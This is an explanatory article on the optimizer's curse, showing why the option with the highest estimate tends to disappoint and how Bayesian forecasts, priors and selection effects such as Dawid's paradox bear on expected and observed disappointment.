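# Expected and observed disappointment of Bayesian decision-makers

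## Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest of several estimates to be too high. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value and expects to receive that amount will on average receive less, even if no single estimate is biased upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the expected value of investments or research projects for the people who must choose between them, and argued that the field did not properly understand the problem.

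*Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for an artificial intelligence course at Berkeley, lists the future performance of mutual funds, the efficacy of drugs as measured in trials, and winning bids at auction as examples of this effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement for an AI system that measures several proposed changes to itself and keeps the one that scores best. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives slow checkout lanes and second dates as further examples.

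The Bayesian agent, the usual model of a rational decision-maker, seems to escape this disappointment. It holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule when data arrive, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Such an agent expects no shortfall, but it may still experience one. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Choosing a restaurant

Suppose someone is choosing between three restaurants she has never visited. Each has a true value, the average enjoyment it would give her over many visits, on a scale from 0 to 10. The true values are 7.0, 7.5 and 6.5, but she does not know them. She estimates each one by averaging a handful of online reviews. Each estimate differs from the true value by some noise, because a few reviewers happened to come on a good or bad night. The estimates are unbiased if this noise would average out to zero over many batches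 of reviews of the same restaurant.

The reviews average 8.2, 7.3 and 6.8. She books the first restaurant and expects an evening worth 8.2, its forecast value. Disappointment is the forecast value of the chosen option minus its true value, so hers is 1.2. (A negative disappointment is a pleasant surprise.) Regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one. Hers is 0.5, because the second restaurant would have been better. Either can occur without the other. If the second restaurant's reviews had averaged 9 and she had picked it, her disappointment would have been 1.5 and her regret zero.

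The dinner may go better or worse than the restaurant's true value for reasons nobody could have forecast, so one evening proves little. Over many choices these accidents cancel, and the average gap between forecast and outcome approaches the average gap between forecast and true value. Smith and Winkler rely on this because the true value of a recommended option is typically never observed. They define true value as the expected value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, whereas a real study might have a budget of $50,000. They also mention an older objection to the word "true", which is that even this value depends on what the decision-maker knows. To check forecasts against the world, "true value" has to mean what an option would yield on average, whether or not anyone knows it.

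Now suppose that before reading any reviews, she believed that most restaurants in town are worth about 7 and very few are worth more than 8. Her prior is that belief expressed as a probability distribution over the true values. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the reviews to give a posterior. The average of the posterior, called the posterior mean, lies in simple cases between the prior's centre and the reviews. If the two deserve equal weight, the first restaurant's 8.2 shrinks to 7.6, and her disappointment falls to 0.6. Her regret stays at 0.5 because that restaurant still has the highest estimate and she still books it.

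The right weight depends on how noisy the estimates are compared with how much the options really differ. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, a plain-language introduction from February 2026, works this out for charities, using the formula from Smith and Winkler's article for bell-shaped distributions:

weight on the estimate = 1 / (1 + (spread of noise / spread of true values)²)

If true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved and the noise has a standard deviation of 50, the weight on the estimate is 0.8. With a prior centred on zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes a forecast of 200.

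### Three options worth nothing

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, so their estimates differ only because of noise. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and is therefore unbiased. An analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, and since the option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85. For any other standard deviation, the average disappointment is 85% of that standard deviation.

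An estimate that is unbiased before the selection is too high on average when its option is picked for having the highest estimate. Over a long run of repetitions, a single option's estimates average zero. They average 0.85 in the third of cases where that option comes out highest, and about −0.42 in the other two thirds. The low estimates never become forecasts, because in those cases another option has a higher estimate and is picked instead.

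The same example gives a disappointment rate, the share of decisions whose outcome falls below the forecast. If each option delivers its true value of zero, the outcome falls below the forecast unless all three estimates are negative, which happens one time in eight. The disappointment rate is therefore seven in eight, although on average the forecast exceeds the outcome by less than one standard deviation.

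Average disappointment grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. Smith and Winkler give figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Russell and Norvig give around 2 for thirty, in a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

None of this is peculiar to the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short general proof. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

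V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m

The left-hand inequality holds because option m is worth at least as much as option k, and the right-hand one holds because k had the highest estimate. The last term is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the disappointment on the left averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise has some chance of lifting another option's estimate above that of m.

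The proof does not require the errors to be independent either, though the size of the effect depends on how they are correlated. Smith and Winkler take two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the estimates are always both too high or both too low, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler thought positive correlation likely in practice, since rival plans for developing one oil field, for instance, may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. The figure of 0.85 therefore overstates the disappointment that many real choices would produce.

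Real forecasts can also be optimistic, which adds to the disappointment caused by selection. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) took four options worth zero and raised every estimate by 0.5. The average disappointment was 1.53, of which 1.03 was due to selection alone. They also tried to separate the two causes in records of 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects, where disappointment means a cost overrun. They attributed only about 24% of the total overrun of $2.77 billion to systematic bias in the estimates. They had to use a statistical model to estimate this share, because no one knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost. The result suggests that selection can be the larger cause, but the percentage is imprecise.

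### When one option really is better

Three identical options are close to the worst case, because even perfect estimates would not distinguish them. Smith and Winkler also considered options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, keeping the noise the same. The disappointment figures they first published for this case were wrong. They published new figures in a one-page note, *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), and attributed the mistake to their simulation model.

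| Spacing Δ | Average disappointment, as published in 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment shrinks as the options separate, but far more slowly than the article suggested. When the best option is one standard deviation ahead of the next, the average shortfall is still more than half a standard deviation. At a spacing of two standard deviations it is 0.21, about four times the published 0.05. The published figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduced them in 2019.

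Smith and Winkler did not say what had gone wrong in the simulation, but it probably compared the winning estimate with the best option's value when it should have used the chosen option's. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how firms pick the winner of an experiment, uses an identity that shows the difference. Disappointment equals regret plus the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option. At a spacing of 1.0, the best option is worth 1 and the winning estimate averages about 1.22. The excess is 0.22, the same figure as in the 2006 article. The remaining 0.32 of the disappointment is average regret, the value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option.

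A method that reduces regret may not reduce disappointment, or the reverse. With the three worthless options, regret is zero whichever one the analyst picks, but disappointment is at its largest. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates kept regret lowest, while other methods gave more accurate forecasts of the winner's value when the options were similar.

Regret becomes serious when some estimates are much noisier than others. titotal simulated thirty charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, but gave half of them estimates with four times as much noise as the rest. Picking the highest raw estimate meant picking a noisy charity 93% of the time. Ignoring the noisy half altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. The noisy charities were no better on average, but their estimates were more likely to have large errors in their favour.

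### Expected by whom?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior, accounting for how noisy each estimate is. The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean and uses that mean as the forecast.

In titotal's simulation, this adjustment worked almost perfectly. It shrank the noisy estimates to a fifth of their size and the others to four fifths, and ranking charities by the adjusted estimates saved more lives than any of the simpler policies. With thirty charities whose estimates were equally noisy, the forecast for the top-ranked charity was as likely to be too low as too high. But titotal had set the spread of the true effects and of the noise, so could put the correct values into the formula. A real charity evaluator sees only estimates, which mix true differences with errors.

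That gap between the simulation and a real evaluation makes the phrase "no disappointment expected" ambiguous, because an expectation is an average that depends on whose probabilities are used. The 0.85 in the three-option example is an average over the noise, with the true values held at zero. The remedy's expected disappointment of zero, which follows from the definition of a posterior mean, is an average over the true values as well, weighted by the prior. The birthday diner who shrinks 8.2 to 7.6 expects to be right on average about restaurants like this one, given her own opinion of how many good restaurants there are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* distinguishes the expectation you compute in order to decide from the one that "the universe" computes afterwards.

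A forecasting method has subjective unbiasedness if expected disappointment is zero when the agent computes it with its own prior and its own model of the noise. It has observed unbiasedness if average disappointment is zero under the true process, meaning whatever produces the restaurants, the reviews and the dinners. The diner can establish subjective unbiasedness before she has eaten anywhere. A friend could test observed unbiasedness by writing down her forecasts and asking her after each meal how it was. If her prior is wrong about the town, her disappointment may not average zero in the friend's record. The claim that a Bayesian should expect no disappointment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose expectation is meant and what the average is taken over.

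## Why a Bayesian expects no disappointment by its own prior

A Bayesian agent expects, under its own prior, to receive on average exactly what it forecasts, no matter how many options it chooses from. This holds for distributions of any shape, and for correlated errors as long as the agent's model includes the correlation.

### The proof

Let y be all the data the agent has seen and μ_i the true value of option i. The agent's forecast for option i is its posterior mean, F_i = E[μ_i | y], where E[… | y] is the average over the agent's posterior given y. Let a be the option with the highest forecast. Disappointment is D = F_a − μ_a.

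1. Given the data, expected disappointment is E[D | y] = E[F_a − μ_a | y].
2. Once the agent has y, it can calculate every forecast. It therefore knows which option a is, and F_a is a plain number that can come out of the average: E[D | y] = F_a − E[μ_a | y].
3. Since a is now one definite option, E[μ_a | y] is that option's posterior mean, which is F_a. So E[D | y] = F_a − F_a = 0.
4. Steps 1 to 3 hold for every possible dataset. Before any data arrive, the agent averages over the datasets it might see, weighted by its own probabilities for them. An average of zeros is zero, so E[D] = 0.

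The diner choosing among three restaurants has already used everything in the reviews to make her forecast of 7.6. She ranked the restaurants from those same reviews, so she learns nothing more about the first one from its coming top.

Step 3 fails for unadjusted estimates. Their errors average zero over many datasets with the true values held fixed, but the chosen option changes with the errors from one dataset to the next. The Bayesian average holds the dataset fixed and lets the true values vary, so the chosen option stays the same throughout.

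The proof doesn't use the fact that option *a* has the highest forecast. The agent could pick the option with the lowest forecast, or the one that comes first alphabetically, and still expect no disappointment. García Rasines, in the lecture slides *Selective Inference*, states the general result that the posterior mean is unbiased under any rule for picking the option, if the true values are drawn from the prior.

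The number of options does not affect the expected disappointment either. Suppose the agent's prior for each true value is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the noise has the same spread, so that each forecast is half the raw estimate. With three options, the highest raw estimate averages 1.20, and the chosen option's forecast and true value both average 0.60. With thirty options, the highest raw estimate averages 2.89, and the forecast and true value both average 1.44. The chosen option's estimate tends to have a larger error when there are more options, but its true value also tends to be higher, and halving the raw estimate is correct in both cases.

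These averages are taken over every set of true values that the agent considers possible. For a particular set, expected disappointment is usually not zero. If all three options are worth nothing, as in Smith and Winkler's example, this agent forecasts 0.42 on average and receives nothing. If one option is worth 3 and the others nothing, it receives about 1.4 more than it forecasts, on average. These disappointments and pleasant surprises cancel when all the possible sets are weighted by the prior.

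Disappointment can also be frequent even if it averages zero. If a research project has one chance in ten of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, its forecast value is 10, and the outcome falls below the forecast nine times in ten. The agent also expects some regret, because it will sometimes pick the wrong option. In the three-option case above, the best option is worth 0.85 on average and the chosen one 0.60, so the expected regret is 0.25.

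### What the proof assumes

The prior must be proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. Statisticians who want to express ignorance often use a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every real number and so has an infinite total. With a flat prior and normally distributed noise, the posterior mean equals the raw estimate, so the agent suffers the full optimizer's curse even though it follows the Bayesian procedure. Steps 1 to 3 still hold formally, but step 4 fails because the agent has no probabilities over datasets to use in averaging.

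Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, measured a closely related failure. He simulated 100,000 genes whose true effects were mostly close to zero, added noise with a standard deviation of one, and used a standard screening procedure to select the 932 most striking measurements. He then gave each gene an interval that should contain its true effect with 95% probability. Intervals based on a flat prior contained the true effect for 95.1% of all the genes but only 65.4% of the selected ones. Intervals based on the correct prior, the distribution that generated the effects, contained it for 95.3% of the selected genes. For one gene measured at 3.40, the flat prior gave a forecast of 3.40 and the correct prior gave 1.68.

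Improper priors cause trouble outside selection problems as well. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors*, found that if people set betting odds from certain improper priors, a gambler can devise a set of bets that takes money from them whatever the truth is. Even with a proper prior, expected disappointment is defined only if the true values have finite means, and some proper distributions have tails so heavy that they have no mean.

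The agent must also compute its posterior means exactly. Most realistic posteriors are too complicated for that, so people approximate the means, for example by averaging a limited number of random draws. Each approximate forecast has some error, so picking the highest one brings back the optimizer's curse, caused this time by numerical error instead of noisy data. Using more draws reduces the curse.

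Steps 3 and 4 use the same distribution twice, once to make the forecast and once to average the disappointment. If the diner forecasts with her prior and her friend averages over the restaurants that are really in town, the terms in step 3 need not cancel. The distribution must also describe how the data reached the agent and cover everything that influenced the choice. If a friend who knows the kitchens steers her towards one restaurant, her choice depends on something outside y, so she should update on the friend's advice as well as on the reviews.

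The outcome must also be the quantity the agent forecast. If the reviews rate the food but the diner cares about the whole evening, her forecasts of food quality can be right on average while her evenings fall short of them. Finally, the forecast must be a mean. The most probable value of the research project described above is zero, and someone who forecast zero would be pleasantly surprised on average.

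### Dawid's selection paradox

Ordinary statistical practice corrects for selection. A classical, or frequentist, statistician judges a method by its performance over repeated datasets with the true values held fixed, and insists on a correction if a researcher tests ten treatments and reports only the best. A Bayesian makes no correction, because the posterior for a treatment is the same whether the researcher chose that treatment in advance or after seeing the data. This conflict became known as Dawid's selection paradox after the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to it in a 1994 paper.

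The conflict is sharpest when the two sides arrive at the same number. Rasines and Young (2020) explain in *Bayesian Selective Inference* that a Bayesian analysis often matches, exactly or nearly, what a classical statistician would report without correcting for selection. Everyone agrees that the uncorrected classical figure is invalid after selection, so it is hard to see how a Bayesian derivation could make it valid.

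Dawid argued that Bayes' rule is sound and the prior is at fault. Rasines and Young illustrate this with a researcher who reports a measurement only if it is above zero. The noise has a standard deviation of one, and her prior for the true value is normal with mean zero and standard deviation λ. Her forecast of the true value is λ²/(1 + λ²) times the measurement, so she halves the measurement if λ = 1 and keeps 99% of it if λ = 10. People choose a large λ to express ignorance, but a researcher who chooses λ = 10 has in effect assumed that selection is harmless. Her prior implies 92% confidence that the true value is more than one unit from zero. Selection hardly biases measurements of values far above zero, because nearly all of them are positive and get reported, and values far below zero seldom produce a report at all.

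Rasines and Young conclude that the choice of prior matters more under selection than without it. Dawid made the same point in a comment on Senn's 2013 blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. He added that a routine choice of prior under selection may lead to "formal posterior inferences you simply should not believe".

### How much depends on the prior

In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), the medical statistician Stephen Senn explained why the Bayesian can ignore the other options. He considered a laboratory that tests several drug compounds and keeps the one that looks most active. He gave each compound's true activity a normal prior with mean zero and variance one, and gave the measurements a noise variance of four. The forecast for any compound is then one fifth of its measurement, regardless of how many other compounds there are or what their results are.

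Senn simulated 1,000 batches of ten compounds. In half of the batches he took one compound at random, and in the other half he took the compound with the highest measurement. He then fitted a line relating true activity to measured activity in each group. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners, against a theoretical value of 0.2. The winners had higher measurements, but a measurement of 3 predicted the same true activity in both groups.

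In Senn's account, anyone who can state this prior already claims to know the average and spread of the whole population of compounds, and that it is normally distributed. To learn that much from experience, they would need to have measured thousands of compounds very precisely, so the other nine results in the batch would add almost nothing to what they know. In the blog post, he drew samples of true values from a normal distribution and compared each sample with the curve it came from. Samples of 10 and 100 matched it badly, and even 1,000 gave only a fair fit. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, describes priors that are vague about a particular value as "infinitely informative about themselves".

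Few people have that kind of knowledge about drug compounds or restaurants. Senn's test is whether further data would make someone want to change the prior itself rather than update it by Bayes' rule. If nine disappointing compounds would make a chemist doubt the whole family, independent priors for each compound do not express the chemist's beliefs.

A hierarchical prior can express what the members of a group have in common, by putting a distribution on the group's average as well as on its members. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical analysis in their treatment of the optimizer's curse, and Senn uses it for compounds that belong to a chemical class. In Senn's version, the class average is uncertain, with variance 1 − γ², and individual compounds vary around it with variance γ². The two variances add up to one, so the prior for any single compound is the same whatever γ² is. When γ² is 1,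 the compounds have nothing in common, which is the original model. When γ² is 0, all compounds in the class are equally active.

To forecast the winner, the agent first uses the other compounds to learn about the class average, and then combines that knowledge with the winner's own measurement. Senn took a noise variance of one half, a winning measurement of 3, and an average of 1 for the other compounds. His formula gives these forecasts for the winner:

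| Variance within the class (γ²) | 2 compounds tested | 5 compounds tested | 100 compounds tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With 100 compounds, the forecast ranges from about 1 to about 2.2, depending only on the agent's opinion about how compounds resemble each other. The data and the agent's opinion of any one compound taken alone stay the same. Someone who had tested a single compound would never have needed an opinion about resemblance. Each of these agents can follow the four steps above and expect zero disappointment, but their forecasts for the same compound can differ by a factor of two, so they cannot all be right on average about the same laboratory.

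The hierarchical prior does not add a correction for having picked the winner. Senn points out that his formula would give the same answer for any compound with that measurement and those companions, whether or not it came top. In a second simulation, with γ² at 0.5, the lines for random compounds and winners separated, but those lines relate a compound's true activity only to its own measurement, leaving out the other nine. An agent that ignores the other nine results has to allow for selection, because the fact that a compound won then gives extra information about its companions, which an agent using all ten results already has.

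One reader of the blog post, Christian Hennig, objected that the paradox might depend on believing in "true" activities. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective view of probability, regarded a prior as a device for predicting observations, without assuming a hidden true value. Senn replied that predictions follow from the same prior, so a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical agent will disagree about the next measurement just as they do about the true value. Hennig conceded the point. De Finetti's view therefore does not avoid the problem.

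### True values redrawn or held fixed

Yekutieli challenged Dawid's conclusion more directly. He argued that selection can change the correct posterior even when the prior is right, depending on how the selection takes place.

In Yekutieli's example, students' academic ability follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each student's observed performance is ability plus noise of the same spread, and colleges admit those who score above zero. A college professor wants to predict the ability of a student in her class who scored 1. The usual calculation gives 0.5. A high school teacher must also predict a student's ability, but a regulation allows predictions only for students who can be admitted. Yekutieli supposes that every student, whatever their ability, eventually has a score above zero that the teacher can use. The teacher's correct prediction for a score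 of 1 is then 0.10.

García Rasines describes the two cases as simulations. The professor's simulation draws an ability and a score together. If the score is too low, it discards both and starts again with a new student. The teacher's simulation draws an ability once, then redraws only the score for that same student until it is high enough.

The difference in the posteriors follows from one quantity. Let s(μ) be the probability that a student of ability μ scores above zero, and f(y | μ) the probability density of score y at that ability. Among scores that pass, the density is f(y | μ)/s(μ) in both recipes, because the passing scores have to share out all the probability. The recipes differ in which abilities survive:

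- If the ability is redrawn with the score, weak students mostly drop out. Abilities among the survivors are proportional to prior(μ) × s(μ). Multiplying by f(y | μ)/s(μ) cancels s(μ) and leaves prior(μ) × f(y | μ), the ordinary posterior.
- If the ability stays fixed, no student drops out, and abilities among the survivors follow prior(μ). Multiplying by f(y | μ)/s(μ) leaves prior(μ) × f(y | μ)/s(μ). Dividing by s(μ) gives extra weight to weak students, who had to be lucky to pass.

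Yekutieli thought Senn's compounds should be treated like the fixed abilities, since each compound is a distinct substance whose activity does not change. For two compounds measured at 0 and 2, with Senn's original prior and noise, the ordinary forecast for the better-looking one is 0.4, while the forecast that treats the activities as fixed is 0.164.

The proof of zero expected disappointment still holds despite this challenge, because it applies to whatever joint distribution of true values and data the agent has. The teacher who predicts 0.10 expects no disappointment under the fixed recipe, and the professor who predicts 0.5 expects none under the other. The proof assumes that the agent forecasts and averages with the same distribution, so it does not cover someone who forecasts with one recipe and averages with the other.

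The ordinary posterior is correct for an agent that makes one choice from one dataset. Such an agent always picks something and never discards a dataset, so no filtering takes place. Yekutieli's 0.164 applies to one named compound in a laboratory that repeats the test on the same pair until that compound wins. A poor compound would need many attempts to win, but his average gives it the same weight as a good one that wins at once.

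Some agents do receive data that someone has filtered in this way. Senn gives the example of a researcher who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the group with the highest average. He writes that a Bayesian must allow for this selection, because all ten groups carry information about the same treatment. The same applies if a company tests a drug repeatedly and publishes only the favourable trials. An agent that treats a published trial as an ordinary one has the wrong model of its data, so it calculates zero expected disappointment for a process that did not produce those data.

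Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, also rejects the view that a Bayesian never needs to adjust. He bases the posterior on the distribution of true values and data given that the data passed the selection, and shows that the resulting change to the likelihood can equally be read as a change to the prior. In Rasines and Young's notation, the adjusted posterior is the one an ordinary Bayesian would reach by starting from the prior divided by the probability of selection. The professor would therefore reach the high school teacher's prediction if she multiplied her prior weight on students of ability −1 by 6.3 and her weight on those of ability +1 by only 1.2. The answer again depends on the prior, as Dawid concluded. The altered prior can be a peculiar statement of belief, though. In the students' case its total weight is infinite, so it is improper, although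 the resulting posterior is proper.

Rasines and Young recommend the adjusted posterior in general, because people often cannot say which recipe describes their situation. They also dislike how the ordinary posterior behaves for particular true values. In their example, the prior is standard normal, the noise variance is 0.2, and only positive measurements are kept. Averaged over the true values behind the kept measurements, the ordinary 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. When the true value is low, they contain it far less often, even at −0.5, where 13% of measurements are positive. They grant that a purist may be content with the average, but expect most Bayesians to find this instability too extreme.

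Following their advice can make forecasts less accurate. If the professor adopted the teacher's adjustment, she would predict 0.10 for students whose ability averages 0.5. She would avoid disappointment in one setting but systematically underestimate in another, and if she were choosing between options, she might pass over good ones. Adjusting a flat prior can also overcorrect. In one case that Rasines and Young calculated, with a true value of zero and all the data used for selection, the posterior median was at or above the truth only 33% of the time, when it should have been 50%. They propose a prior designed for the selected data, which raised the figure to 48%.

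### What a simulation from the prior can check

Researchers often test a Bayesian method by simulation, and in doing so they can easily assume the thing that is in doubt. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, describes the standard check. The researcher draws a true value from the prior, then draws data from the model given that value. She runs her software on the data to get a set of draws from the posterior, and notes where the true value ranks among them. After many repetitions, every rank should be equally common.

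The true value and the data come from the agent's own joint distribution, so given the data, the true value is a draw from the posterior and should look no different from the draws that the software produces. The same procedure can test for disappointment by drawing true values for several options from the prior, generating data, letting the agent choose, and subtracting the chosen option's true value from its forecast. The average difference over many repetitions should be close to zero. If it is clearly positive, there is an error in the calculation, perhaps because the agent is choosing between forecasts with large numerical errors.

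A good result, however, is not evidence that the prior is correct. If the diner wrongly believed that most restaurants in town were worth 9, her simulation would generate towns where most restaurants were worth 9. Her forecasts would match these simulated values on average, so she would pass, as she would with a prior centred on 7 or 2.

Senn described his own simulations as a picture of the knowledge contained in the prior and the noise model. He called them superfluous in principle, since the formula already gives the slope of 0.2. The near-perfect forecasts in titotal's charity simulation are no evidence for a prior either. To test a prior, a researcher needs true values, or at least outcomes, that the prior did not generate.

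## What an outside observer should expect

Suppose the diner thinks a typical restaurant in this town is worth 7, and a friend who has eaten here for years thinks 6.6. Both read the same reviews and give them the same weight. The diner forecasts 7.6 for the first restaurant, and the friend would forecast 7.4. The friend therefore expects the diner to be disappointed by 0.2, although the diner expects no disappointment. For any Bayesian agent and any observer, the disappointment the observer expects is the agent's forecast minus the observer's.

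### The gap between two forecasts

Write p for the agent's joint distribution of true values and data, and q for a different one. Here q can be another person's prior and noise model, or it can be the true process. The agent sees data y, forecasts F_i = E_p[μ_i | y] for each option, and picks option a. An observer who has the same data knows which option the agent picked and what it forecast, so the only uncertain part of the disappointment is the true value:

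E_q[D | y] = E_p[μ_a | y] − E_q[μ_a | y]

The first term is the agent's posterior mean for the chosen option, and the second is the observer's posterior mean for the same option. To get the expected disappointment before any data arrive, the observer averages this gap over the possible datasets, using q for their probabilities:

E_q[D] = E_q[ E_p[μ_a | y] − E_q[μ_a | y] ]

If p and q are the same, the gap is zero for every dataset, which is the agent's own guarantee. If they differ, the average gap depends on how the agent chooses, because the rule for choosing determines which gaps are included in the average. Picking the highest forecast favours options that the agent rates more highly than the observer does.

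With normal distributions, the gap has two parts. Let m_p and m_q be the prior means, and let w_p and w_q be the weights that the agent and the observer put on an option's estimate y_a. Then

gap = (w_p − w_q)(y_a − m_q) + (1 − w_p)(m_p − m_q)

The last part comes from assuming the wrong average. The diner's friend disagrees with her only about the average, so the gap is 0.2 for every restaurant, chosen or not. The other part comes from giving the estimates the wrong weight, and it grows with the distance between the winning estimate and the average. An agent that gives its estimates too much weight can be right on average about all its options and still overrate the one it picks.

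The formula assumes that the choice depends only on y. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) simulated a common exception in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. To be launched, a product change had to pass a threshold on two measures in a randomised experiment, such as clicks and revenue, but the analyst forecast its effect on revenue from the revenue data alone. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, the Bayesian forecasts shrank the revenue estimates far too much, because they did not account for passing the clicks threshold, which was itself evidence of a good effect on revenue.

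### True values held fixed

If an observer already knew the true values, q would put all its probability on those values. The observer's posterior mean for the chosen option would then equal that option's true value whatever the data, and the formula would reduce to the average of F_a − μ_a over the noise. This is the classical statistician's average, which was +0.42 for the agent that halved its estimates of three worthless options.

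Smith and Winkler's corrected figures also cover options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ. Calculated from those figures, the same agent's average disappointment is about +0.3 when Δ is 0.4, close to zero when Δ is 0.9, and about −0.8 when Δ is 2.0. The agent's prior has a standard deviation of one, and three draws from such a prior have an average spacing of 0.85. So the agent overestimates the value of its choice on average when the options are more alike than it expected, and underestimates it when they are more different.

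For a single option with no choice involved, a classical result rules out any forecast that is both Bayesian and unbiased at every true value, unless the data reveal the truth exactly. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick proved it for squared error. *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates* (1988), by Bickel and Mallows, states the two requirements as a pair of mirror-image equations. With F the forecast and μ the true value, they are:

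- E[μ | y] = F, meaning that the forecast is the posterior mean.
- E[F | μ] = μ, meaning that the forecast averages to the true value, whatever the true value is.

If F and μ have finite variances, the proof takes a few lines. It calculates the average of the product Fμ in two ways.

1. Fix the data first. F is then a known number and μ averages F, so E[Fμ] = E[F²].
2. Fix the true value first. μ is then a known number and F averages μ, so E[Fμ] = E[μ²].
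3. The average squared error is E[(F − μ)²] = E[F²] − 2E[Fμ] + E[μ²]. Replacing one copy of E[Fμ] by E[F²] and the other by E[μ²] leaves zero.

A forecast with zero average squared error is always exactly right. *Bayes estimation* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, points out that this is restrictive, because any data that could arise under one true value must be impossible under every other. Restaurant reviews don't meet this condition. The errors of a Bayesian forecast average zero over the prior, so they must be positive at some true values and negative at others.

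Suppose a doctor tries a medicine on eight patients and wants to forecast its success rate. Her prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so if k patients recover, her forecast is (k + 1)/10. If the medicine never works, she always forecasts 10% and is always disappointed. If it always works, she forecasts 90% and is pleasantly surprised. The unbiased forecast is k/8, but after eight failures it would commit her to believing that the medicine can never work. *Bayes estimation* gives the same two formulas and considers the Bayesian forecast's bias the lesser fault.

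The notes also prove the theorem without assuming that the true values have a finite variance, or even a mean. One example is a Cauchy prior, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, combined with a single measurement with normal noise. The posterior mean still exists for every measurement, and its mean squared error is finite. A finite mean for the true values is therefore sufficient but not necessary for expected disappointment to be defined.

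Bickel and Blackwell (1967), in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extended the result to other ways of scoring errors, each with a corresponding definition of bias, and gave counterexamples showing where it fails.

Improper priors are a further exception. With a flat prior and normal noise, the posterior mean is the raw estimate, which is unbiased at every true value although it is often wrong. Consonni and Veronese (1993), in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, interpret the pair of conditions as a kind of ignorance, in which the agent knows so little beforehand that it adopts whatever it observes as its estimate. They also tried to make the theorem hold for improper priors by treating an improper prior as the limit of proper ones and requiring only that forecast and truth lie closer together than any stated distance, with probability one. This works in some cases where the noise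 multiplies the true value, but no prior can achieve it where continuous noise is added to a true value that could be any real number.

The flat-prior agent shows the risk of treating unbiasedness at every true value as the goal. Its estimate of each option, taken alone, is unbiased in this sense, but the agent still suffers the full optimizer's curse when it chooses among the options.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that choose among several options. Step 2 of the proof fails for them because the noise affects which option they choose, so the true value of the chosen option can vary even when the true values of all the options are fixed. Determining whether some Bayesian agent could have zero average disappointment at every set of true values would require a separate argument. The formula gives the answer for particular cases.

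### A prior with the wrong spread

Take an agent with three options, each with one estimate whose noise variance is 1. The agent's prior for each true value is normal with mean zero and variance 1, so it halves every estimate. Suppose the true values in fact come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. The correct weight on an estimate is then v/(v + 1), and the average disappointment is

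c × (1 − v) / (2√(1 + v))

where c is the average of the highest of the standard normal draws, 0.85 for three options. The table rounds each figure separately.

| Variance of the true values (v) | Correct weight on an estimate | Average forecast for the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.19 | +0.28 |
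| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.51 | −0.57 |

The agent follows the same procedure in all four rows and expects zero disappointment in each, but it is correct only in the third. In the last row it is too sceptical, and the chosen option turns out much better than forecast.

Errors in the noise model have the same effect as errors in the prior. If the agent correctly believes that the true values have variance 1 but assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when it is actually 1, it gives the estimates a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Its average disappointment is then 0.36.

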